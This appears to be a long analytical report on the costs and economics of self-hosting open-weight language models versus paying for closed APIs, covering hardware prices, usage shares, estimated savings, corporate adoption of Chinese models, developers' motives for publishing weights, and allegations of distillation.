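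Cost comparisons often go wrong by mixing up input and output tokens. Lambda's server produced 1,454 output tokens a second. Dividing the server's whole rent by its output tokens gives $13 per million, three times Z.ai's output price. But the $13 also covers processing the input, which Z.ai would have billed separately.

### What changes with Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has almost four times as many parameters as GLM-5.2, but Moonshot trained it to work with most of them stored in four bits each. Its weights therefore take up 1,560 gigabytes, only about twice as much memory as the one-byte version of GLM-5.2. That is slightly more than the 1,536 gigabytes on eight B200s, but it fits on eight B300s, which have 2,304. Nebius charges $76 an hour for eight B300s, or about $55,500 a month, compared with $31,500 a month for eight H200s.

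umans.ai tested such a server with requests of 8,192 input and 1,000 output tokens, clearing the cache before each round. It produced 552 output tokens a second with 16 simultaneous requests, the load that the company judged safe, and 907 when pushed further. Counting the input as well, a million tokens cost $4.16 at the safe load and $2.53 at the higher one. Moonshot's API, at $3 for input and $15 for output, would charge $4.31. Self-hosting therefore breaks even at 97% of the safe load or 59% of the higher one.

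K3 does better than GLM-5.2 in this comparison largely because its API costs more. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not price its model as a discount substitute for closed ones. That advantage has since shrunk, because Moonshot charges a third less for K3.1 Pro, whose weights are the same size. The two models share a base model, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The same mixture of tokens costs $2.87 through the K3.1 Pro API. If K3.1 Pro runs at K3's speed, self-hosting breaks even at 88% of the higher load but does not break even at any level of use up to the safe load.

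Caching lowers both the cost of self-hosting and the price of using an API. On a coding-agent workload, SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* measured 6,083 tokens a second per processor, nearly ten times the rate at umans.ai's safe load. Reused input probably explains much of the difference. At Nebius's price, a million of these tokens cost $0.43. Moonshot's API would charge about $0.71 for a million K3 tokens if 90% of the input came from the cache and 1% of all tokens were output. Self-hosting would then break even at roughly 61% utilization.

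The choice of processor matters more for K3 than for smaller models. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* reports a cost of $4.85 per million tokens on H200s, which could serve only about one session at a time. On racks of 72 linked GB300 processors, the cost was between $0.05 and $0.22, depending on how fast each user received tokens. A company that already owns many H200s can run GLM-5.2 on them, but they would be of little use for K3.

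Eight B300s are also a minimum. Moonshot recommends 64 or more linked processors, which would cost about $444,000 a month at Nebius's B300 price. umans.ai settled on groups of 32, at about $222,000 a month at the same rate, with separate machines for processing prompts and generating answers.

### Idle hours, spare machines and staff

Most organisations are busy for only part of the day. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) compares buying hardware with paying for an API, and its monthly capacities correspond to 176 hours at full speed, which is about eight hours each working day, or 24% of the month. An organisation that rented H200s at Nebius's price, ran them at full capacity during those hours and left them idle the rest of the time would pay nearly $11 per million tokens, more than for Opus 4.8. It could avoid paying for idle hours by shutting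 the server down each evening, but the cloud company might not have one available the next morning.

A company can use some of its idle GPU time for work that can wait, such as translating its archive or classifying old documents overnight. Nebius also rents out spare H200s from $0.79 an hour but can take them back, so they suit jobs that can stop and restart.

A service that people depend on needs a second server in case the first fails, and someone to maintain it. Two servers with eight H200s apiece together cost $63,000 a month, and half the time of an engineer paid $200,000 a year brings the total to about $71,000 a month. This raises the break-even volume against Opus 4.8 from 4.4 billion tokens a month to 9.9 billion.

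Half an engineer's time may not be enough to run the largest models. In K3's first week, umans.ai tried five server arrangements and two serving programs. The first arrangement worked, but its 16 B200s could safely handle only two agent sessions at once, which would cost $68 an hour per session at Nebius's prices. Adding processors does not necessarily help. When Patil spread one copy of a model over four A100s instead of two, output rose by a third but the cost per token rose by half, so running a second copy would have been a better use of the money.

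Rent normally includes electricity. An owner pays for it separately, but it costs far less than the hardware. A server with eight H200s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, which at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour comes to $1,100 a month before cooling. In the 2025 study, 16 A100s for Kimi K2, a predecessor of K3, cost $240,000, or $6,700 a month if they last three years.

Small models run on graphics cards made for gaming. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested models with 8 to 27 billion parameters and found running costs of $0.001 to $0.005 per million tokens. Those costs exclude the price of the card, so the time to break even depends as much on volume as it does for large servers. At a million tokens a day, a machine with Nvidia's RTX 5090 would take about 24 years to pay for itself against a cheap API. At 30 million a day, it would take less than ten months.

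### Cost per finished task

Models with similar prices per token can differ in cost per task because some use more tokens. Artificial Analysis found that GLM-5.2 wrote an average of 43,000 output tokens per task on its Intelligence Index, including about 37,000 for reasoning, the working that a model writes out before it answers. GLM-5.1, which is the same size and has similar API prices, used 26,000. GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher but cost $0.46 per task, compared with $0.25 for GLM-5.1.

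Output, at $4.40 per million tokens, accounts for only $0.19 of that $0.46. Most of the rest must be input, since an agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier steps as it works. To match GLM-5.2's output cost, Opus 4.8 would have to finish the same task in about 7,600 output tokens. Costs also vary widely among open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro used 37,000 output tokens per task, nearly as many as GLM-5.2, but cost only $0.05 per task.

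A server like Lambda's takes about 16 minutes to generate 43,000 tokens with GLM-5.2. Running 32 tasks at once, it would finish roughly 120 an hour at $0.56 each, if the mixture of input and output stayed the same. At a tenth of that load, each task would cost $5.60. The operator can use fewer tokens by choosing a lower reasoning setting for simple tasks, though the answers may get worse.

Models that charge more per token do not always use fewer tokens. Claude Fable 5 charged about 7 times as much as GLM-5.2 for input and 11 times as much for output. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, it cost 13 times as much per task ($31 against $2.40), according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. Fable 5 also did much better work, leading by 321 points on a chess-style rating scale, which would normally mean winning about 86% of direct comparisons.

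Whether Fable 5 is worth $28.60 more per attempt depends on how much a failure costs. If a user can tell at once whether an attempt has worked, the average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, and GLM-5.2 would be cheaper as long as it succeeded at least 8% as often as Fable 5. Token prices matter less the more human time each attempt takes. If a person has to spend $15 worth of time checking each attempt, the costs rise to $17.40 for GLM-5.2 and $46 for Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 must succeed at least 38% as often to be cheaper.

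### Which users gain from which option

Self-hosting a large model to save money makes sense only for the fairly few organisations that have billions of tokens of steady work a month, cheap access to processors and engineers who know how to run them. A company that owns suitable servers with spare capacity is in the best position because it has already paid for the hardware. Smaller organisations can also save money if a small model is good enough and they have plenty of routine work for it.

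Privacy can justify self-hosting even when it costs more. ThakiCloud's *The Open-Weight Model That Matches GPT-5.5 at One-Sixth the Cost* lists finance, government and defence as fields where rules may forbid sending data to an outside API. ThakiCloud has an interest in this argument because it sells systems for running models on customers' premises, but where such a rule exists, the price of an API is irrelevant. Data is best protected on hardware the organisation owns, because prompts sent to a rented server still pass through another company's machines. In either case, the organisation has to keep the system secure itself.

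Customisation is another reason to self-host. The operator can fine-tune the model on its own records and decide how to trade speed against cost. It can also keep one version for years, which protects it against losing access. Hosted services seldom promise a maximum delay for each request, as Patil notes, but the owner of a server can reserve capacity to meet one. However, other customers have no use for a heavily modified model, so a host can't spread the cost of the server across them, and the model's owner has to keep the server busy alone.

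For most people who want a large open-weight model, a third-party host is cheaper and easier. The host combines requests from many customers, so it keeps its servers busier than any one of them could. Fifteen providers offered GLM-5.2 in December 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2*. Hosts also suit organisations that cannot use a Chinese developer's own service. GMI Cloud, which sells hosting, argues that Z.ai's API is unsuitable for personal data protected by European law because the traffic passes through infrastructure subject to Chinese law. A host elsewhere avoids that problem, but the customer must trust the host's promises about storing prompts.

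A closed API is the better choice when only the strongest models can do the job, or when mistakes would cost more than the tokens. It also suits people who don't particularly need an open-weight model and whose work is too light or irregular to keep a server busy. Customers can often pay less than the list price, since the main closed developers offer about 50% off for jobs that can wait and charge far less for cached input. However, the developer receives their prompts and decides how long each model stays available.

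## Prices, usage and savings observed in the market

In summer 2025, buyers paid on average a fraction as much per token for open-weight models as for closed ones, a saving that supporters of open-weight models often cite. By mid-2026, the saving depended on which models were compared, because some developers had begun to charge much more for their best open-weight releases.

### List prices

The table gives developers' own API prices in dollars per million tokens, with the date each price applied. The GPT-5 price comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). The last two columns combine the input and output prices, the first assuming that 90% of tokens are input and the second assuming an even split.

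| Model | Access | Date | Input | Output | 90% input | 50% input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | Mid-2026 | 1.40 | 4.40 | 1.70 | 2.90 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | October 2026 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 2.80 | 6.00 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | July 2026 | 3.00 | 15.00 | 4.20 | 9.00 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | November 2025 | 1.25 | 10.00 | 2.13 | 5.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | Mid-2026 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 7.00 | 15.00 |
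| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | Mid-2026 | about 10 | about 50 | about 14 | about 30 |

When 90% of tokens are input, GLM-5.2 is 76% cheaper than Opus 4.8 but only 20% cheaper than GPT-5, and Kimi K3 costs twice as much as GPT-5.

In July 2026 the investor Tunguz (2026) compared the prices of open-weight frontier models with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, also at 90% input. On the same price lists, the median open-weight model was about 15% cheaper and the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was roughly 90% cheaper. About half the open-weight models were therefore less than 15% cheaper or cost more than GPT-5.2.

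The choice of closed model for the comparison matters just as much. GPT-5.2 was already seven months old, and both CAISI and SemiAnalysis had found GLM-5.2 roughly level with it. That makes Tunguz's 15% closer to the saving at equal ability than a figure based on the newest closed model would be. GLM-5.2 is 88% cheaper than Fable 5, but Fable 5 does better work.

The price gap between two models depends on the mix of input and output, unless the ratio of output price to input price is the same for both. OpenAI charged eight times as much for GPT-5's output as for its input, while Z.ai charges about three times as much for GLM-5.2's. GLM-5.2 is therefore 48% cheaper than GPT-5 for equal amounts of input and output, but 12% more expensive for input alone. Output costs five times as much as input for both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 4.8, so K3.1 Pro is 60% cheaper whatever the mix.

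Discounts can change which model is cheaper. If a closed developer halves its price for jobs that can wait and the open-weight host offers no such discount, an open-weight model that was 15% cheaper becomes 70% more expensive. Discounts on cached input have a similar effect. If cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal price, a model with a list price of $3 per million input tokens costs $0.57 per million when 90% of them come from the cache.

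Nagle and Yue found a much larger gap than Tunguz's median. In summer 2025, closed models averaged $1.86 per million tokens and open-weight ones $0.23, 87% less. They used only input prices, took the cheapest host for each model and gave heavily used models more weight. Their open-weight average also includes many small models, whereas Tunguz compared only frontier models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's input price of $2 is higher than Nagle and Yue's average for closed models.

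Nagle and Yue attribute the low prices mainly to competition among hosts. When they collected their data, sixteen companies offered DeepSeek V3, but only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Open-weight models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

### Shares of tokens and revenue

The best public data on usage come from OpenRouter, the service that passes requests on to many hosts. It records the model and number of tokens used for each request. Its customers can switch models easily, so they may be more willing than most to try open-weight ones. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles between 0.3% and about 1% of the market, depending on how they measure it.

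One study used daily figures from May to September 2025 to estimate each model's revenue, multiplying its tokens by its price. Open-weight models handled 21% of tokens on average but earned only 4% of revenue. In the week of 14 September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek's, the highest earners among open-weight models, brought in $76,000.

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from the same service, focusing on the year to November 2025. They work for OpenRouter and its investor, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Open-weight models' share of tokens was rising and reached about a third by late 2025, which is consistent with the lower average for the summer. Chinese open-weight models accounted for as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks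 of 2025.

The same study shows what people used the models for, based on about 0.25% of prompts, which OpenRouter classified by topic with the users' consent. Roleplay, which includes interactive fiction and chatting with invented characters, made up about 52% of open-weight tokens, and programming made up 15 to 20%. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models suit roleplay because they often have fewer content filters. Uses varied by developer. Programming accounted for 40 to 60% of the tokens handled by Alibaba's Qwen models, while roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's.

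By July 2026 the shares had reversed. Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open-weight models handled 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be assigned to an open or closed model. This figure is a snapshot, and a few very large customers could change it.

Closed models can receive most of the spending even when open-weight models process most of the tokens. If open-weight tokens still cost 16% as much as closed ones in July 2026, as they did on average in 2025, closed models would have received about 74% of spending that month. If the ratio had risen to 40%, the price of K3.1 Pro relative to Opus 4.8, they would have received about 53%.

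OpenRouter is also small compared with the largest hosts. In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues put the volume at Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, at more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's API handled daily at the end of March. At that rate, Fireworks processes as many tokens in two and a half days as the whole *State of AI* dataset contains.

### Downloads

OpenRouter and the hosts have no record of models that people run on their own machines, but download counts cover some of that use. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites a congressional report which found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading open-model site over the preceding year. Developers also publish modified versions of each other's models. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that by March 2026 they had made more than 100,000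 from Qwen, the most for any model family on Hugging Face.

Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. A company can download a model once and use it to answer millions of customers, while an automated test may download the same model every night without doing any real work with it. Small models are probably overrepresented because they are easy to run at home. Download counts are better evidence of which models developers build on than of which models process the most tokens.

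### An estimate of $24.8 billion in missed savings

Nagle and Yue also asked how much customers could have saved by choosing open-weight models more often. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for closed models that had an open-weight alternative with both a higher benchmark score and a lower price. They then moved all of the closed model's tokens to the alternative and calculated:

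**Saving = tokens used × (closed model's price − open-weight model's price)**

Qwen3 235B scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a science benchmark (75% to 67%) and a coding benchmark (52% to 46%). It cost $0.18 per million input tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1.

Repeating the calculation with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among possible replacements (the best performer, the cheapest or the best value) gave savings of 57% to 80% of all OpenRouter revenue. The median was 71%, or about $32 million over 14 weeks.

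To estimate savings for the whole market, Nagle and Yue started from a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which put spending at $8.6 billion in the first half of 2025. Assuming exponential growth, they estimated full-year spending at $35.1 billion. At a savings rate of 70.6%, that would mean savings of $24.8 billion. Using two other estimates of the market's size and the full range of savings rates, they got figures from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion, which they describe as order-of-magnitude estimates.

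The calculation treats two models as interchangeable if the cheaper one scores higher on a single benchmark. It leaves out reliability, speed, writing style and everything else the benchmark does not measure. It also assumes that switching costs nothing and that both models use the same number of tokens, which is often untrue of reasoning models.

The extrapolation also assumes that the rest of the market resembles OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue think this makes their estimate conservative, because OpenRouter's customers are probably keener on open-weight models than most. But a large company with difficult work may buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI because no open-weight model can replace theirs. Such customers could save less.

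Much of the $24.8 billion does not depend on open weights. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model. Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash cost OpenRouter customers an average of $0.15 per million tokens, while a widely used version of DeepSeek V3 cost $0.39, according to Aubakirova and colleagues.

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much more users of open-weight models would have paid if forced to switch to the cheapest closed model of equal or better quality. Across the whole market, the extra cost was only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. This is a better estimate of what open weights directly saved their users in 2025, but it leaves out any pressure that open-weight models put on closed developers to lower prices and the value of being able to modify a model.

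### Companies that use open-weight models

The most detailed information about individual companies comes from a US congressional investigation into the use of Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) obtained documents and briefings from all three companies and reported their findings in November 2026. The committees chose these companies because of concerns about Chinese models, so the three are not a representative sample.

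Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. Bot Mutiny reports that one is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. According to HaystackID's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test*, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied on Qwen because it was fast and cheap.

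Price matters a lot for work of this kind. Suppose each of 250,000 daily summaries takes 3,000 tokens of input and 200 of output. At the list prices above, the summaries would cost about $1.8 million a year with Claude Opus 4.8 and $460,000 with GLM-5.2. A small model could cost even less, if it can write an adequate summary.

DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, each with at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). That threshold is low enough to include fairly small projects. 葉's *美國企業為省成本轉用中國AI 開放權重成主因* (2026) reports that Andy Fang, a DoorDash co-founder, said the company had saved a great deal by giving simpler tasks to Moonshot's models.

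DoorDash's research laboratory said that the open-weight Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's closed Fable 5 both outperformed and cost less than the Anthropic models it had used before, according to Quartz (2026). Fable 5's list price is high, so its saving presumably came from finishing tasks with fewer tokens or attempts. A company can therefore also cut its bill by switching to a better closed model.

Anysphere makes Cursor, a popular coding tool. It built Composer 2, the main model it sells under its own name, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. IANS reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. The Trump administration has considered making companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, to discourage them from relying on the technology, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

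Other companies have also announced a switch. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up, dropped Anthropic's models entirely for DeepSeek V4, 葉 reports. According to Slashdot, the chief executives of Lindy and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase are among those who publicly promote Chinese models as a way to cut costs. Such statements show that the models are good enough for some commercial work, but executives whose switch failed have less reason to post about it.

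Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had never paid a Chinese developer. Their use of Chinese models therefore adds nothing to those developers' sales, even if it replaces purchases from Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Why closed models keep most of the spending

In 2025, open-weight models handled a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens at about a sixth of the price of closed models, so they could not have earned much more than 4% of the revenue. This does not explain why customers chose closed models for the other four fifths. Nagle and Yue found that even among models with similar prices and benchmark scores, open-weight ones were used 63% to 88% less, though some versions of the analysis were too imprecise to rule out no difference.

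Quality on difficult tasks is probably the most important reason. *Interconnects* argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open-weight ones with similar scores, especially for people who keep giving them new kinds of problems. For repetitive work, though, a company can test a cheaper model on a single task until it is satisfied. Spending patterns are consistent with this. Anthropic's models took more than 60% of spending on programming through OpenRouter for most of the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied. If a few dollars' worth of tokens saves a programmer an hour, a cheaper model that makes more mistakes is not worth the money it saves.

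Customers also paid more for models they preferred. In that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about five times as much per token as DeepSeek V3 but got about twice the use. Across all models, those priced 10% lower got only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. Because better models usually cost more and the comparison doesn't separate price from quality, a developer that cut its price might gain more use than these figures suggest.

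Switching models seems to be difficult for some systems but not for most. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. The same should hold for companies leaving a closed model. Prompts tuned for one model may work badly with another, and the team has to test everything again. On OpenRouter, changing models takes little technical work, yet closed models handled most tokens in 2025. The difficulty of switching cannot alone explain that, and the reversal by July 2026 suggests that many of these customers moved once they found open-weight models worth using.

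Some customers stay with a model for months. About 40% of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later, a much higher rate than among people who started after them. Aubakirova and colleagues think these early users had found the first model that could do a particular job and then built their systems around it. But the figures would look much the same if those users had just preferred the model.

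Trust and support are harder to measure. A large supplier can offer a contract, technical help and someone to hold responsible. Managers may also feel safer choosing a familiar name. Nagle and Yue met organisations that worried that foreign operatives might intercept their queries to a foreign-trained model even if it ran locally, but this evidence is anecdotal. Relying on one supplier is also risky. 葉 reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, gave the Trump administration's suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos as an example. Cohere competes with Anthropic and benefits from such doubts.

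Products built around closed models are another major reason for their revenue. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, to the general public in May 2025, and by August 2026 its annualised revenue had grown by more than $65 billion, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Claude Code's subscribers pay for the software around the model as well as for the model's answers. Both OpenRouter studies leave out subscriptions to such products and to chatbots, so they may understate closed developers' share of all spending on AI.

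Revenue figures also understate the role of open-weight models, because much of the spending connected with them goes to companies that did not train them. When a programmer subscribes to Cursor and uses Composer 2, the money goes to Anysphere, although Moonshot trained the underlying model. When a company runs Qwen itself, it pays for processors and engineers. *Interconnects* expects businesses built around open models to capture more value in total than the frontier laboratories, with the money spread over many firms.

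## Why developers publish weights and how rivals are affected

Developers of open-weight models pay to train them and then let other companies sell them. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan ($317 million) on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than twice its revenue, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). It still published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June. Lambert thinks most Chinese developers, like Anthropic and OpenAI, mainly want to build the best model they can. In Lambert's view, the Chinese developers began publishing weights because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially in Silicon Valley.

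### Reaching users through other firms' machines

Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3. TechNode (2026) reported that requests in the first 48 hours had pushed the company's machines close to their limit, and that it reserved its capacity for existing subscribers. US export controls on advanced chips make such a shortage hard to fix with money alone. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said earlier in the year that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026).

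Once the weights are public, other companies can serve the customers that Moonshot cannot. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that publishing weights makes use of computing capacity that others have already built. Chan thinks the chip shortage makes this strategy more attractive, though it does not fully explain why Chinese developers adopted it.

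K3's licence requires large hosts to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to a Reuters report summarised by Outlook Business. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not agreed on how to split the revenue or audit the number of tokens.

A 30% share of a partner's sales would be a good deal for Moonshot, which would earn it without running any machines. By comparison, Z.ai's gross profit on its API business, or what remains after the cost of providing the service, was 24.6% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

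Every request that an outside host handles frees a little of Moonshot's own computing capacity, but this does not solve the shortage of chips for training. Moonshot is already planning Kimi K4, a much larger model that would need more of Nvidia's advanced processors, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* (2026).

### Selling what goes with the model

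Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one becomes cheaper, people tend to buy more of the other, so a company that sells ink has a reason to want cheap printers.

Models and processors are complements. Suppose a business spends $100 on AI, with $60 going to computing and $40 to the model developer's margin. If a free model of the same quality removes the margin, the same budget buys two thirds more computing. The chip maker gains as long as the business has more work for the model to do.

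An analyst says in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that Nvidia can offer powerful open models cheaply because its main goal is to sell chips, and that this could put pressure on Anthropic's prices. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter against restricting open-weight models, and that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign it.

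However, Nvidia benefits only if people run the models on its processors. Z.ai says it runs its models on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips and used only Chinese-made chips to serve GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model released in August. Ahmed (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*, links Huang's defence of open weights to keeping Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, relevant.

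Cloud companies such as Amazon have a similar motive, since they rent out the machines. In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, the analyst Ben Thompson extends the argument to China. The country leads in areas such as robotics, which would benefit from cheap, widely available AI. In a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source and described AI as moving into the physical world. This may explain why the Chinese government favours open weights. It explains Moonshot's choice less well, because the company sells access to models and has to recover the cost of training them.

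### Trust, feedback and outside improvements

Companies are reluctant to send their data to a little-known developer, and more so if it is Chinese. Open weights let cautious customers test a model and run it in their own country, as Airbnb does with Qwen. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, thinks Chinese developers publish weights partly out of ideology and partly because they are behind. In a post of 17 July 2026, which onusoz (2026) reproduced in full, Ball wrote that very few people would pay for Chinese models that are not at the frontier.

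Z.ai says it needs the wide distribution that open release brings to get feedback from real tasks. By late August its platform had 7.4 million business and developer users, 144% more than at the start of the year. Its models also improved a great deal over those months, so the growth cannot all be credited to open release.

The feedback comes mainly from the hosted service. Before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.ai offered it under a code name on OpenRouter and the coding platform OpenCode. Users put more than 62 trillion tokens through it in six days, before they could download the weights or knew who had made it. Open release may attract developers who later use the API, but this trial shows that a company can find users and collect feedback without releasing the weights.

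Outside research can also improve a developer's next model. Kimi K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention, a design that governs how the model draws on earlier parts of a long text. It is similar to Gated DeltaNet, a method from late 2024 that owed much to academic researchers. Lambert notes that recent models from Ai2 and Alibaba use related designs. Moonshot estimates that changes in design and training together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability.

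Researchers can share methods in papers without releasing a model, but weights give other researchers something to experiment on. Lambert observed in February that researchers in the United States and China worked on Meta's Llama when it was the best open model, and that Qwen has since taken its place. The developer of the standard model benefits from this work for free, but so do its rivals. Publishing weights may also help with recruitment, since researchers can show others what they have built, but there is little public evidence of how much it helps.

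### Price pressure on closed developers

One argument is that open weights hurt closed developers by lowering prices for tasks that both kinds of model do equally well. Competition among hosts pushes the price of an open-weight model towards the cost of running it. If customers can switch easily, a closed developer cannot charge much more for the same tasks, so those sales contribute little to the cost of training. The developer must recover that cost from work that only its newest models can do, before open-weight models catch up. On Raschka's index, Claude Fable 5's lead over open-weight models lasted at most 148 days.

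Writing in Stratechery, Thompson disputes the step in the argument about price. Hosts still have to pay for computing power, and in a market for identical goods the supplier with the lowest running costs does best. In his example, three suppliers can each produce ten units, at $10, $15 and $20 each. If buyers want 25 units at $20, they need all three suppliers, and the price settles near $20. The cheapest supplier then makes a $10 profit on each unit, while the most expensive makes none.

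Thompson thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably have among the lowest costs for an answer of a given quality, because they operate at large scale and their models use fewer tokens. If so, they can make money even on tasks that open-weight models do equally well. Thompson also argues that the shortage of processors keeps everyone's prices high. Prices could fall once supply catches up, although the closed developers could then sell far more tokens.

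Z.ai's results fit the point about shortage. Its average API price roughly doubled between January and late August 2026, while the number of tokens it processed grew more than 40-fold. Competing hosts also offered GLM-5.2, but this did not stop Z.ai from charging more. Some of the price increase must reflect better models, which would sell for more in any market.

Reported revenues are a rough test of the whole argument. The figures for closed developers come from The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Most of the others come from *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, LatePost's September 2026 report on Moonshot's plan to go public.

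| Developer | Best models in mid-2026 | Revenue over a period | Annualised revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | – | Over $65 billion (end of July) | The Standard |
| OpenAI | Closed | – | Over $25 billion (earlier in 2026) | The Standard |
| Z.ai | Open-weight | $142 million (January–June) | $1.6 billion (August) | Z.ai, LatePost |
| MiniMax | Open-weight | $117 million (January–June) | Over $800 million (August) | LatePost |
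| Moonshot | Open-weight | – | Over $300 million (mid-June) | LatePost |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | About $71 million (January–July) | – | LatePost |

Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than 20 times that of Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot combined. The comparison is rough because the figures are from different dates and companies use "ARR" to mean either recurring revenue, such as subscriptions, or all recent revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic uses the second meaning, while Z.ai and MiniMax have not made clear which they use, according to LatePost.

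Even so, the gap is wide enough to rule out the strongest version of the argument, that a free near-substitute leaves closed developers without a business. The milder version, that closed developers will earn their margin on their newest models, is harder to test because total revenue does not show how much each model earns or costs to run. There is also no way to observe what Anthropic would have earned if Kimi and GLM had stayed closed.

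### Distillation and free-riding

Closed developers also complain that if a rival distills their models and publishes the weights, research they paid for helps to lower their own prices. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic accepts that distillation can be legitimate, since developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but it objects to rivals copying its models' abilities in breach of its terms.

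In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of an even larger campaign. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that Chinese firms had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives Anthropic's September figures. These cover periods of different lengths, so the table also shows a daily average.

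| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the allegations. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

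China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the September advisory the next day, calling the claims groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This reply defends distillation in general but does not address the allegation about fraudulent accounts. Thompson objects on different grounds, arguing that the closed developers trained their own models on other people's work from the internet, so it is unclear who has been wronged.

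The number of exchanges does not measure how much distillation improved any model. People with different interests agree that distillation alone does not explain Kimi K3's performance. Ball, despite working for one of the companies allegedly copied, wrote that distillation could not explain it away. Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little at most. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls K3 "somewhat distilled" in *On Kimi K3* and estimates that it is at least four months behind the closed frontier, most likely six.

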